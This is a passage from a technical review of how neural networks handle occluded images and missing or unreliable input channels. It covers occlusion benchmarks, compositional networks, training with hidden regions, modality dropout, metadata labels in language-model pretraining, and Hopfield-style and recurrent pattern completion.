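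The networks ranked in a similar order whichever occluder hid the object, and Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when comparing models. But their statistical test rules out only unrelated rankings. ViT-B, for example, came eighth of 14 with up to half of the object hidden by real occluders, but last on every artificial type.

The arrangement of the hidden area also affects recognition. A diffuse occluder, such as a fence or foliage, leaves many small gaps that show parts of the object. Kassaw and colleagues measure diffuseness as the average share of an occluding pixel's neighbours that are not part of the occluder. At high levels of occlusion, Swin nearly matched people when solid grey boxes hid the object, but it fell well behind them when grids or slanted lines did. The researchers report a difference of about 9% between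 boxes and the diffuse patterns.

In another test, Kassaw and colleagues covered the same share of each image with squares between 1 and 16 pixels wide. Swin trailed people most when the squares were 4 pixels wide or less. Swin divides an image into patches of about 4 by 4 pixels, and they hypothesise that larger squares can cover whole patches and leave others clean, while smaller squares affect every patch. Each of these two human comparisons used only five people and about 250 images.

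Colour can affect people and networks differently. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion*, King, Aminoff and Leeds (2026) drew stripes across 80 photographs, using black, a colour from the object or a colour from the surrounding scene. They showed 165 people each striped image for 150 milliseconds, followed by an unstriped one, and asked whether the two objects were of the same kind. Accuracy was 93.0% without stripes, 87.4% with black stripes, 87.1% with object colours and 85.5% with scene colours. Among the three kinds of stripe, only the difference between black and scene colours was statistically significant.

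Older convolutional networks did worst with black stripes and best with scene-coloured ones, whereas two of the three transformers, like people, did slightly worse with scene-coloured stripes. The convolutional networks may have done better with scene-coloured stripes because these create weaker false edges. The comparison with people is loose because the networks had to choose among 1,000 categories. The networks' accuracy also changed with the angle of the stripes, and most transformers did worst with diagonal ones.

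IRUO's occlusion levels record how much of an object is hidden but not which parts, so they cannot show how much recognition depends on whether, for example, an animal's head or its back remains visible.

### Networks with an explicit occluder model

A compositional network represents an object as an arrangement of parts and explains the rest of the image separately. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the final classification layers of VGG-16 with such a model. It works as follows:

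1. VGG-16 converts the image into a grid of features, and the model compares the features at each position with a dictionary of common patterns, many of which resemble parts such as tyres.
2. For each class and each of four typical viewpoints, the model has learned which patterns to expect at each position.
3. A separate occluder model, learned from photographs without the objects of interest, estimates how common each pattern is anywhere in natural images.
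4. At each position, the network uses whichever model explains the features better.

The score for one class and viewpoint is

s = Σₚ max(Eₚ, Oₚ),

where Eₚ is the object model's score at position p and Oₚ is the occluder model's. The class with the highest score wins, and the positions where Oₚ is larger form a map of the occluder.

For example, suppose a car fills four positions, the last behind a lamp post. On a logarithmic scale, the car model might score −1, −1, −1 and −12, and a bus model −4, −4, −4 and −2 because the post resembles a door frame. The totals are −15 for the car and −14 for the bus, so the bus wins. If the occluder model scores −5 everywhere, the car's total rises to −8 and the bus's stays at −14. The occluder model limits how much a single position can count against the right answer, although the fourth position still favours the bus.

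Kortylewski and colleagues tested the network on vehicles partly hidden by real objects. They compared ordinary training against Cutout, which blanks out squares of the training images, and CutPaste, which adds artificial occluders.

| Accuracy (%) | None hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, unoccluded training | 99.1 | 88.7 | 78.8 | 63.0 |
| VGG-16, Cutout | 99.3 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 75.3 |
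| VGG-16, CutPaste | 99.3 | 92.3 | 89.9 | 80.8 |
| CompositionalNet, unoccluded training | 99.4 | 95.3 | 90.9 | 86.3 |
| CompositionalNet, CutPaste | 99.4 | 95.8 | 91.8 | 90.4 |

They concluded that CompositionalNet's architecture was innately robust to occlusion, and that standard networks were not robust even after heavy training on occluded images. When training used only unoccluded images, switching from a standard network to CompositionalNet raised accuracy by 23 points at the highest occlusion level. The evidence at that level is weaker for the claim about heavily trained standard networks, because the 5.5-point gap between CompositionalNet and VGG-16 with CutPaste amounted to only four of the 73 images.

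On IRUO, however, Kassaw and colleagues found that CompositionalNet came last overall. It trailed VGG-16 at every occlusion level, by 7.6 points with nothing hidden and by 11.4 with more than half of the object hidden. They suggest that IRUO's greater variety of scenes and objects explains the reversal.

A more specific reason may be the model's design. Its four viewpoints, with parts in expected positions, suit a rigid vehicle, but a cat can curl up or stretch out. Kassaw and colleagues had also removed boats and road vehicles from IRUO because few were unoccluded. When a class model fits poorly, the occluder model may fit even the visible parts better, in which case the network discards useful evidence. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

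A longer version of the 2020 work, also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), describes a conflict between two ways of coping with occlusion. Classification benefits from features that stay the same when something covers the object, while locating the occluder requires features that change. The model that combined both approaches did best, but locating the occluder more accurately tended to make classification worse.

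### Training with hidden regions

Cutout and related methods hide part of the training image instead of changing the architecture. They teach somewhat different things.

- Cutout fills a square with a constant value. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) compares it to dropout applied to connected regions of the input. The network has to use several parts of an object because any one may be missing, but it meets no realistic occluders.
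- Random erasing varies the size and proportions of the hidden rectangle and often fills it with random values, so the network also learns to disregard meaningless detail.
- CutMix fills the rectangle with part of another training image and divides the label by area. If a piece of a car covers 30% of a dog photograph, the target is 70% dog and 30% car. The network learns to recognise parts beside real distractions, but also to name the occluder instead of ignoring it.
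- Masked-image pretraining hides many patches and trains the network to reconstruct them from the rest. It needs no labels and teaches how parts of an image predict one another. In a masked autoencoder, a common version, the network receives only the visible patches and knows where the gaps are, which is not true of real occlusion.

Cutout raised VGG-16's accuracy on heavily hidden vehicles by 12 points, and the more varied CutPaste raised it by 18. Augmentation helped much less, if at all, on IRUO. When real occluders hid more than half of the object, Swin scored 59.4% on the full test set without extra augmentation, 59.7% with Mixup and 58.1% with CutMix. ResNeXt did slightly worse with either method than without. However, modern transformers often use both methods in their original training, so Swin may already have benefited somewhat from them before any extra augmentation.

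The colour of the squares used in training also affects accuracy. King and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on small photographs with Cutout squares that were either black or in colours taken from each image. On test images with similarly coloured squares, the model scored 61.6% without Cutout, 62.3% after training with black squares and 65.7% after training with coloured ones. On unoccluded images, the two versions of Cutout scored almost the same. As with noise and blur, training helped most when the training images resembled the test images.

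Hiding random patches of training images may not prepare a model for extreme occlusion. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) trained a model this way to estimate which way an object faces. The model was the best or close to the best with up to 60% of the object hidden, but fell behind competing methods at 60–80%. Those methods used different training data and image sizes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the patches.

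### Occluded actions in video

In video, an occluder and the person behind it can move at the same time. *On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* (Modi, Vineet and Rawat, 2024) tested systems that name an action and locate the person performing it throughout a clip. The measure was video mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and counts a prediction as correct only if the action is right and the predicted region overlaps the true one well enough. The main benchmark adds pictures of everyday objects to clips of 24 actions from UCF, a standard collection.

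| System | Original clips | Occluded clips, no occlusion training | Occluded clips, occlusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC, convolutional | 54.4 | 39.8 | 44.1 |
| YOWO, convolutional | 48.8 | 31.2 | 44.9 |
| VideoCapsuleNet, convolutional | 75.5 | 42.2 | 49.9 |
| VideoCapsuleNet, transformer | 83.1 | 67.3 | 81.6 |

The transformer version scored 67.3 without occlusion training, while the best of the other systems scored 49.9 with occlusion training. Occlusion training raised the transformer's score to 81.6, almost matching its score on the original clips.

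The result does not show that transformers are inherently robust. The transformer version did poorly when Modi and colleagues trained it from scratch instead of from weights pre-trained on Kinetics, a large set of action videos. The transformers also trained for 1.5 times as many epochs as the convolutional networks. Removing VideoCapsuleNet's capsules, groups of units that each tend to represent one object, lowered the transformer's score slightly, from 67.3 to 64.1.

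The gains also shrank on real occlusion. On 1,743 clips from YouTube, occlusion training raised the transformer's score only from 10.5 to 12.1. Randomly blanking out some of its input patches as well raised the score to 14.3, the best result. About a third of the people in these clips were not occluded, so the low scores probably have other causes too, such as unfamiliar footage or several people in one frame.

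### Adjusting to the severity of occlusion

OASIC, the 2026 method from Gijzen and colleagues, removes the occluder's misleading detail and then chooses a classifier suited to the amount of object that remains. It has four steps:

1. Compare each patch of the image with patches from clean reference photographs, and score how unusual it is.
2. Paint the most unusual regions a uniform grey, using a threshold chosen separately for each image.
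3. Average the scores over the whole image to estimate the severity of the occlusion.
4. Classify the grey-masked image with a network trained for that severity.

The networks in step 4 all started from DINOv2 and were then trained on images with grey regions, whose coverage ranged from zero to a maximum that differed for each network. Gijzen and colleagues found that each network did best near its own maximum, so no single network was best at every severity. OASIC adjusts to each input by switching networks, whereas the clean-trained model in the two-cue example could not adjust.

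Gijzen and colleagues tested recognition of 196 types of car behind artificial masks filled with real foliage, smoke or rubble. Without any remedy, foliage and rubble lowered accuracy more than smoke or plain grey did, although they hid the same share of the image. Measured by the area under the curve of accuracy against severity, OASIC scored 18.5 points higher than a network trained on images occluded by foliage and 23.7 points higher than one trained on clean images. Grey masking and the choice of network both contributed to the gain.

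The method is worst at finding the occluder when the occluder covers most of the image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, its score for separating foliage from the rest of the image fell from 95.6 with 20% hidden to 66.8 with 80% hidden, and its score for rubble fell from 94.4 to 58.4. Gijzen and colleagues did not test OASIC on naturally occluded cars.

### Completing hidden shapes

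A masked autoencoder's reconstructions show what it predicts for the hidden part of an image. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied how those predictions depend on the training images. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who made LAION-C.) When they masked one dot in a symmetrical pattern and moved its distant counterpart, the reconstructed dot moved too, although everything near the gap stayed the same, so the network was using the overall arrangement. It does this in one pass, whereas recurrent and associative networks can complete an input over repeated steps.

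Li and colleagues then trained two copies of the same pre-trained network for another 500 epochs, one on 100,000 natural images and the other on "texforms", versions of the same images that keep much of the texture and colour but break up the overall structure of objects.

Each test shape had two plausible completions, both consistent with every visible pixel. With one arm of a cross hidden, for example, a network could continue the nearby straight edge (local) or restore the arm to match its opposite (global). The table gives the average squared difference between the reconstruction and each completion, so the lower number in a pair marks the completion closer to the network's output.

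| Training | Cross: local / global | Circle with lobes: local / global |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.225 / 0.050 | 0.074 / 0.050 |
| More natural images | 0.269 / 0.073 | 0.062 / 0.067 |
| Texforms | 0.007 / 0.247 | 0.022 / 0.122 |

Texform training reversed the network's preference on the cross and produced a clear local preference on the lobed circle. The two copies of the network had the same architecture, starting weights and length of training, so the difference came from the training images. Texform training also weakened the network's completion of illusory contours, the edges that people see between suitably placed fragments.

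Li and colleagues measured reconstruction on simple artificial shapes and trained each copy only once. They did not test whether a network that restores the missing arm of a cross is also better at recognising a half-hidden animal.

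## Missing and unreliable input channels

A system with several input channels can lose one of them completely while the others stay intact. For example, a speech recogniser that uses sound and video gets no lip movements when the speaker turns away. Although the sound may be enough to recognise the words, a network that always had both channels in training often does worse on sound alone than a network trained on sound alone.

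Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, tested speech recognition on Mandarin conversations recorded at home with a television on. A sound-only recogniser got 25.1% of characters wrong, and adding video lowered this to 21.1%. When blank frames replaced all of the video, the audio-visual system's error rose to 26.7%, higher than that of the sound-only recogniser. Maheshwari (2024), in *Missing Modality Robustness in Semi Supervised Multi Modal Semantic Segmentation*, reports that multi-channel networks that assign every pixel of a scene to a category were also less accurate than single-channel networks when one channel was missing.

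*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) describes the usual test. A model trains on complete inputs (x₁, …, x_M), where M is the number of channels, and at test time a blank replaces one channel, either a stream of zeros, a special marker or a learned "empty" value. The blank may act as false evidence, as a dead sensor's zero did in the two-cue example when zero was not halfway between the classes. Separately, the model may never have learned to use the remaining channels alone.

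*MSNN-LINet* (2026) reports an extreme case of the second problem. A network with separate input streams reached about 95% accuracy on its training data using all the streams, but only about 20% using a single stream. Training the streams together had left each one weaker than if it had been trained alone.

### A guiding cue of varying quality

In *Brain-Informed Speech Separation for Cochlear Implants*, Gajecki, Althoff and Nogueira study an input channel that is present but unreliable. Users of cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve through electrodes, find overlapping voices very hard to follow. Their system uses a cue to select which of two talkers to isolate. Brain recordings could supply this cue, because brain activity follows the changing loudness of the attended voice more closely than that of other voices.

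The network converts the sound and the cue into two sets of features and multiplies them element by element. It computes a mask of values between 0 and 1 from the product, applies the mask to the sound features, and turns the result into a stimulation pattern for 22 electrodes. If the cue's features were all zero, the product would also be zero and the mask would no longer depend on the sound, so the network cannot easily work from sound alone.

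Gajecki and colleagues vary the cue's quality by adding independent Gaussian noise, and measure its reliability as the correlation between the noisy cue and the clean one:

ρ = 1 / √(1 + σ²_noise / σ²_cue),

where σ_cue is the standard deviation of the clean cue over time. Noise increases the variance of the noisy cue but not its covariance with the clean cue, so the correlation falls. It is 0.71 when the noise has the same spread as the cue, 0.45 when it has twice the spread and 0.24 when it has four times the spread.

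They trained the same network in three ways:

- **Clean:** the cue never has any noise.
- **Rising noise:** the cue is clean until epoch 10, when noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 begins. The noise then grows by 0.05 every five epochs and reaches its maximum of 0.6 at epoch 65.
- **Mixture:** each epoch has a 30% chance of a clean cue, a 65% chance of the noise level that the rising schedule would use, and a 5% chance of a random level below that.

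They then measured how much closer the output was to the wanted voice than the unprocessed sound was, at different values of ρ. After clean training, performance rose almost linearly with ρ, so the network depended heavily on cue quality. After training with rising noise, performance improved with ρ at first but dropped when the cue was very good. Gajecki and colleagues attribute the drop to the late epochs of heavily degraded cues, which fits the tendency of noise schedules to improve performance most on the conditions trained last. The mixture gave steadier performance across the range.

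All three networks had the same architecture, so training accounts for the differences. It is less clear that the noise in the mixture needs to increase during training. A fourth network, trained from the start on the same clean and noisy cues in random order, would have tested this. Training could end early if a network stopped improving, so the three may have trained for different lengths of time.

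The largest limitation is that Gajecki and colleagues computed the cue from the target speech itself, by averaging the size of the sound wave 64 times a second, rather than from brain recordings. The clean cue therefore contains part of the answer, since it shows how loud the wanted voice is at each moment as well as which voice to follow. In practice, another system would have to estimate the cue from brain recordings, and it could pick the wrong talker. Independent noise does not simulate that error, because it makes the cue vaguer without pointing to the other voice. The results for different values of ρ also appear only as curves in a figure, so it is hard to say exactly how much the mixture helps.

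### Training with channels removed

Cue dropout prepares a network for missing channels by removing them at random during training. *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026) applies it to a system that diagnoses faults in heavy-vehicle engines from text, sensor readings and stored fault codes. The method works as follows:

1. For each batch of training examples, switch off each channel with a probability of 20%, independently of the others.
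2. If this would switch off all three, keep at least one on.
3. Replace the features of each switched-off channel with zeros.
4. Combine the channels, make a prediction and update the network as usual.
5. After training, use every available channel and put zeros in place of any that are missing.

With these settings, about half of the batches contain all three channels, two-fifths contain two and a tenth contain only one. Handling missing channels was one reason for using dropout. Another was that without it, combining all three channels did not consistently beat using text alone, because the network relied on its strongest channel and treated the others as noise.

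In the two-cue linear model, setting cue A to zero in half of the training examples changes the relative weights of A and B exactly as much as adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to A in half of them, so it causes the same small loss of accuracy on complete inputs. A model that could detect whether A was present would avoid this loss by keeping the clean-trained weights for complete inputs and using B alone otherwise. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes similar methods, which give the network learned markers that show which channels are available.

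The dropout rate can differ between channels. *MTVDiff* (2026) turns thermal images of faces into ordinary photographs, using a depth map and a text description as additional inputs. During training, it drops the thermal image and the depth map each 10% of the time and the text 50% of the time, because text is the least likely of the three to be available when the system is used. The system still works with the thermal image alone, but does better with all three.

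Jin (2025), in *Multi-Modal Embedding-based Target Speaker Enhancement*, tested a much higher rate. The task was again to isolate one speaker, this time using video of their lips. Some versions also used facial expression, a photograph of the speaker's face or a recording of their voice. Jin trained each version once without dropout and once with 80% dropout, then tested it with 0%, 40% and 80% of the lip and expression input missing. The photograph and voice recording were always available. The scores are signal-to-noise ratios in decibels. Higher is better, and the unprocessed sound scores −4.9.

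| Cues | No dropout in training: 0 / 40 / 80% missing | 80% dropout in training: 0 / 40 / 80% missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lips | 12.2 / 7.9 / 3.0 | 12.3 / 12.2 / 12.1 |
| Lips and expression | 12.6 / 8.2 / 1.7 | 12.7 / 12.4 / 12.1 |
| Lips and voice recording | 13.0 / 10.2 / 8.0 | 12.1 / 12.9 / 12.8 |
| All four | 13.1 / 8.8 / 6.9 | 13.2 / 13.0 / 12.9 |

Without dropout, an extra cue could make the system more fragile. Adding expression to lips improved the score on complete input but lowered it from 3.0 to 1.7 when 80% of both was missing. With dropout, the scores barely fell as more of the input went missing, and all but one were slightly higher on complete input too. The exception, 12.1 for lips and voice recording, may be a misprint, since the other two quality measures improved in that test.

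Jin did not test dropout rates between 0% and 80%, so a lower rate might have worked just as well. Some recordings contained only one speaker and background noise, so the network could find the speaker without any visual cue. This may partly explain why losing most of the video did so little harm.

### The cost on complete input

Dai and colleagues found that dropout had a drawback. They blanked out video frames during training and tested their recogniser with different shares of the frames missing. The table gives the percentage of characters it got wrong. The last three networks started from the weights of the one trained on complete video.

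| Training | 0% missing | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 | 25.13 |
| Complete video | 21.14 | 23.77 | 25.57 | 25.87 | 26.65 |
| Frames missing in every example | 23.26 | 23.68 | 24.27 | 24.95 | 25.91 |
| Frames missing in half of the examples | 21.72 | 22.56 | 23.37 | 24.46 | 25.64 |
| Half of the examples, from trained weights | 21.53 | 22.47 | 23.65 | 24.55 | 25.90 |
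| Same, with a teacher | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 25.45 |
| Same, with a teacher and adapters | 21.11 | 21.77 | 22.78 | 24.02 | 24.94 |

The network trained on complete video was already worse than the sound-only network when half of the frames were missing. Removing frames from every training example helped there but raised error on complete video by 2.1 points. Keeping half of the examples complete gave better results on every test and reduced that increase to 0.6 points.

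Dai and colleagues attribute the worse results on complete input to a growing reliance on sound. Sound carries most of the information about speech, so a network trained with the video often blanked out can do well by relying less on video in general. It then makes less use of lip movements, which could help in a noisy room. As evidence, they report that raising the dropout rate made the network's error curve, transcripts and internal features more like those of a sound-only recogniser. They also cite earlier studies in which dropping the dominant channel, rather than the weaker one, slightly improved results on complete input.

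Their remedy uses two copies of the network. The first, the teacher, has trained on complete video, and its weights no longer change. The second, the student, starts with the same weights and trains on clips with missing frames, while the teacher receives the same clips complete. The student's loss is

L = 0.1 · L_match + 0.9 · L_speech,

where L_speech measures errors in the transcript and L_match measures how far the student's internal features are from the teacher's. To match the teacher, the student has to make up for the missing frames using the sound and the frames around the gap, so ignoring the video no longer pays.

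The teacher lowered error by 0.4 to 0.9 points at every level of missing video, compared with a network with the same starting weights and kind of training data. It also removed the increase in error on complete input. The architecture contributed too, since error rose by 0.25 to 0.42 points when Dai and colleagues blocked the flow of sound features into the video part of the network.

Even with a teacher, the network remained slightly worse than the sound-only recogniser when all the video was missing. For that case, Dai and colleagues bypassed the video part of the network and added adapters, small sets of extra weights that switch on when there is no video. This lowered error to 24.94%, just below the sound-only recogniser's 25.13%. However, they also trained the adapters on altered copies of the sound recordings, and a small adapter trained without those copies had an error of 25.35%.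 Some of the final gain may therefore come from the extra training data.

Other fields have adopted similar designs. *Robust Multimodal Segmentation with Representation Regularization and Hybrid Prototype Distillation* (2025) first trains a teacher model on complete input, then a student model on input with random channels missing. It reports gains of 1.0 to 4.6 percentage points over the best earlier methods on three image-segmentation benchmarks.

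Differences between the tasks may explain why dropout hurt performance for Dai and colleagues but barely did for Jin. A speech recogniser can transcribe most words from sound, so it can do fairly well without the video. In Jin's lips-only version, the sound often contained two voices and only the lips showed which one to keep, so the network had to continue using the lips whenever they were available. Nobody has tested this explanation by applying the same dropout method to both tasks.

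Designers can fill in a missing channel instead of training the network to cope with a blank. Wu and colleagues describe several ways to do this, such as repeating the last video frame, borrowing data from a similar example or generating the missing channel from the others. Some borrowing methods choose an example with the same label, so they work only in training, when the label is known. A generated channel contains no new evidence about the scene. A depth estimate made from a colour photograph, for example, can be no more informative than the photograph and what the system learned beforehand. The estimate cannot raise the best achievable accuracy, but it may help a network that expects both channels get closer to that limit.

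### When dropout starts and stops

The timing of dropout can matter as well as the amount. *MSNN-LINet* compares four dropout schedules. In its experiments, dropout from the first epoch did not stop the network from learning basic features, contrary to warnings in earlier work. Switching dropout on midway through training was more disruptive, and the network did not fully recover before training ended.

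However, starting from a trained network does not always cause problems. In the speech experiments, Dai and colleagues trained two networks with dropout, one from the start of its audio-visual training and the other from the weights of the complete-video network. The second was 0.2 points better on complete video and 0.3 points worse with no video. These differences are small, and the second network had trained for longer overall. It may have avoided the lasting disruption seen in *MSNN-LINet* because it had a full new round of training in which to adjust.

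What happens after dropout stops also matters. *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) tracks how much a robot's control network depends on language instructions, camera images and the robot's own state, as three shares that add up to 1. The method combines dropout with a penalty on unequal shares. It raises the dropout probability during training, then lowers it to zero.

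Before dropout began, the penalty alone had brought the shares to 0.29 for language, 0.37 for vision and 0.34 for the robot's state. Dropout lowered vision's share to 0.19, but it returned to 0.37 once dropout stopped. Under another dropout method used for comparison, vision's share was back at 0.95 by the end of training. The shares were the same before and after dropout, so the penalty seems to have kept the final network balanced. The tests on a real robot used only five trials per condition, too few to measure the practical benefit precisely.

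### Source labels in language models

Language models can similarly become dependent on a cue. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) uses the name of each training document's source website as the cue. A joke and a biography about the same person look less contradictory when each is labeled with its source. But users rarely supply this label, so the model also has to work without it.

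One method puts a label in front of each document for the first 90% of training and leaves it out for the last 10%. The model is trained to predict the text after the label, but not the label. The models had 1.6 billion parameters and were trained on 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then tested without labels on ten sets of questions.

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No labels | 55.7 |
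| Labels on every document | 50.3 |
| Labels on 90% of documents, in random order | 56.4 |
| Labels for the first 90% of training, then none | 56.7 |
| No labels, 50% more training data | 56.7 |

The model that always had labels did much worse without them, and two of the ten tests accounted for about three-quarters of its total decline. Leaving out the labels for a tenth of training was enough to turn the decline into a gain, and the resulting two-phase model matched a standard model trained on 240 billion tokens.

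Comparing the third and fourth rows comes close to the shuffled control that most studies of noise schedules lack, because both models saw labels on the same share of documents. Random mixing accounts for 0.7 of the 1.0-point gain over standard training, and the order accounts for the other 0.3. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. They estimated the random variation in the average score at about 0.1 points by repeating only the last 10% of training, so the variation between full runs could be larger. An unlabelled phase of 20% worked as well as one of 10%, and a phase of 30% did slightly worse.

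Replacing each website's name with a random string did not change the average score. The label therefore seems to help by showing which documents come from the same site, even if the model knows nothing about that site. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels sped up training, and that a model trained with them on 60 billion tokens matched a standard model trained on 100 billion.

Models can come to depend on labels even when some of their training data lacks them. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small transformers on artificial sentences. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, defined by five choices, each between two sets of rules. Labels revealed some or all of these choices in half of the training sentences and were blank in the other half. The table shows the share of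 sentences that were grammatical when the trained models completed them without labels.

| Choices revealed by labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

With a short prompt, the models trained on detailed labels failed almost completely, although half of their training sentences had no labels. They failed because their internal features then contained little or no information about which grammar was in use, as simple classifiers trained on those features showed. The models trained without labels had learned to work out the grammar from the first few tokens. With longer prompts, the other models could work it out too, and some then did better than the models trained without labels.

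The models had about the same average error in predicting the next token when measured without labels, so this standard measure would not have revealed the failure. The main tests by Gao and colleagues also put five worked examples before each question, which gives a model plenty of context. Consistent with this pattern, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that training with website labels improved results when the prompt included five examples, but not when it included none.

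Developers have also used labels at a much larger scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open language model whose training documents began with labels for their type, language, subject area and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model learned to predict the labels as well as the text. After that, the labels stayed in place but no longer counted towards the loss, so no training effort went into predicting them. Unlike the unlabelled phase used by Gao and colleagues, this change does not give the model practice at working without labels.

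## How architecture affects recovery from partial input

Training examples affect which cues a network learns to use. When some of those cues are missing, the architecture affects how the network can combine the rest. Some networks fill in the missing values, while others compute an answer directly from the visible ones.

### Recalling a pattern from a fragment

An associative memory restores a stored pattern from part of it. In the version that John Hopfield described in 1982, the weight between two units records how consistently they had the same value in the stored patterns. A small example has four units and two patterns, p₁ = (1, 1, 1, 1) and p₂ = (1, 1, −1, −1). Its weights are

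W = (p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ) / 4,

where each product is a table of the pattern's values multiplied pair by pair. Units 1 and 2 agree in both patterns, so the weight between them is 0.5, and the same is true of units 3 and 4. Units 1 and 3 agree in one pattern and disagree in the other, so their weight is 0. Each unit also has a weight of 0.5 to itself, which many versions leave out.

To recall a pattern, the network multiplies the cue x by W. Each unit becomes 1 if its input is positive and −1 if it is negative, and keeps its value if the input is zero. The network repeats this until nothing changes. The inputs can also be written as

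Wx = [(p₁·x) p₁ + (p₂·x) p₂] / 4,

where p·x is the overlap between a stored pattern and the cue. A pattern that fits the cue better therefore has more influence on the result.

| Cue | Overlap with p₁ | Overlap with p₂ | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | (1, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | p₁ |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | Cue unchanged |
| (1, 1, 1, −1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | Cue unchanged |
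| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2 | −2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | Cue unchanged |

With one value missing, the network recovers p₁ in a single step. The second cue fits both patterns equally well, so if the patterns are equally common, no architecture can exceed 50% accuracy on it. In the third cue, one wrong value creates the same tie as two missing ones.

The last cue fits only p₁, but the network still fails to complete it. The network would have the same weights if it had stored (−1, −1, 1, 1) instead of p₂, and that pattern also fits the cue. A network that compared the cue directly with each stored pattern would choose p₁. This failure therefore comes from the architecture, unlike the failure on the second cue, which comes from the missing information.

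More elaborate memory models do not necessarily recall better. *Learning Hippo* (Corradetti and Corradetti, 2026) describes a Hopfield-style memory with ten types of brain cell and several learning rules, tested on recalling handwritten digits with half of the cue masked. The model did not significantly beat a minimal version on the measure chosen in advance. In the largest test, two of five random starts scored clearly above chance, and the other three scored close to chance.

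### Recurrent completion of partly visible objects

*Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to pictures of objects. In the study, 21 people sorted pictures into animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. Each of the 13,000 pictures showed only randomly chosen parts of one of 325 objects and appeared for 25 to 150 milliseconds. People were right 80% of the time with about 35% of the object visible and 59% of the time with about 10% visible, compared with 20% for guessing.

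When a noise pattern immediately followed the picture, people's accuracy fell sharply on partial objects, but on whole objects it fell only at the shortest viewing times. Tang and colleagues took this as evidence that people complete partial objects through recurrent processing, in which signals pass back and forth after the first sweep through the visual system.

In the next test, a simple classifier learned the five categories from a pre-trained AlexNet's features for whole objects, then classified partial ones. AlexNet's weights stayed fixed. The classifier did worse than people at every visibility below 40%, and newer feedforward networks, including ResNet-50, also did worse than people. Training AlexNet further on the whole objects did not help at low visibility.

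Tang and colleagues added Hopfield-style connections among the 4,096 units of a late AlexNet layer, which significantly raised accuracy on partial objects, to 57%. They set the connection weights using only whole objects and let the network run until it settled. Accuracy fell to 37% when they switched the input to a noise pattern after two steps, but was 58% when they switched it after 256 steps. Noise has a similar effect on people.

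However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of recurrence, because the added layer also stored one pattern for each whole object. If these patterns included the test objects, the recurrent network had stored complete versions of them that the ordinary classifier lacked. Tang and colleagues also deliberately excluded partial objects from training, so their main result concerns damage the networks had not seen in training and does not show what a feedforward network could learn from examples of that damage.

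A recurrent network with a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a feedforward one with a layer for each step. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) uses this equivalence to reject the claim that some tasks require recurrence. A recurrent network can still be more efficient, because it reuses the same weights and can run for longer on harder inputs.

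Older simulations also suggest that the choice of feedforward network matters. In *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition*, one feedforward network did very badly on occluded objects, while another with sparser activity did much better. The paper's recurrent network did better than the sparser one only at high levels of occlusion.

A network may also be able to recognise an occluded object without completing it. *Neuroimaging Findings on Amodal Completion* describes the neocognitron, an early feedforward network that could recognise occluded objects once it had an extra layer to suppress the occluder's contours. A later version added feedback to reconstruct the hidden parts.

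### Depth and the order of computation

*Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* (Kang, Midler and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 architectures, each trained on occluded images five times with different random starting weights. In each image, one item, such as a boot or a pullover, covered 50–75% of another, and the main task was to name both.

Recurrent networks were more accurate than feedforward networks with the same number of layers. But a feedforward network with 12 convolutional layers was more accurate than most of the recurrent networks and nearly matched the best one, which ran for ten steps. Accuracy rose with computational depth, the number of successive transformations between input and answer, and levelled off above a depth of about eight. A recurrent network's computational depth is its number of layers plus its number of repeated steps.

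The deep feedforward network also had four times as many units per layer as the basic one, so depth was not the only difference between them. However, the number of parameters was only weakly related to accuracy across the 23 architectures. A recurrent network limited to one step did worse than all the others, although it had as many parameters as the versions that ran for more steps. Forcing layers of the deep feedforward network to share weights, as the steps of a recurrent network do, made it slightly less accurate, so repeating the same computation had no advantage in itself.

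Kang and colleagues found that recognising the occluder first can help a network recognise the object behind it, an effect they call explaining away. Once a network has identified a boot in front of a pullover, for example, it can attribute the pullover's odd shape to the boot. Recurrent networks usually named the hidden object more accurately when they had to name the occluder one step earlier. Naming the hidden object first did not help them name the occluder, which was fully visible.

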